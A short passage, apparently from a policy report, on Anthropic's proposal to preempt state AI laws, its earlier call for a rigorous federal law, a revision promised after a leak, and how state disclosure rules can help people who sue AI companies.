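Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that Congress should act on (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). In June the company had urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

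The override mainly concerns regulation, not compensation, so it differs from the shield that Anthropic opposed in Illinois. But regulation can also help people who sue. If a state makes a company publish a safety plan or incident report, an injured person can learn from it what the company knew and promised to do, instead of having to find out through a lawsuit.
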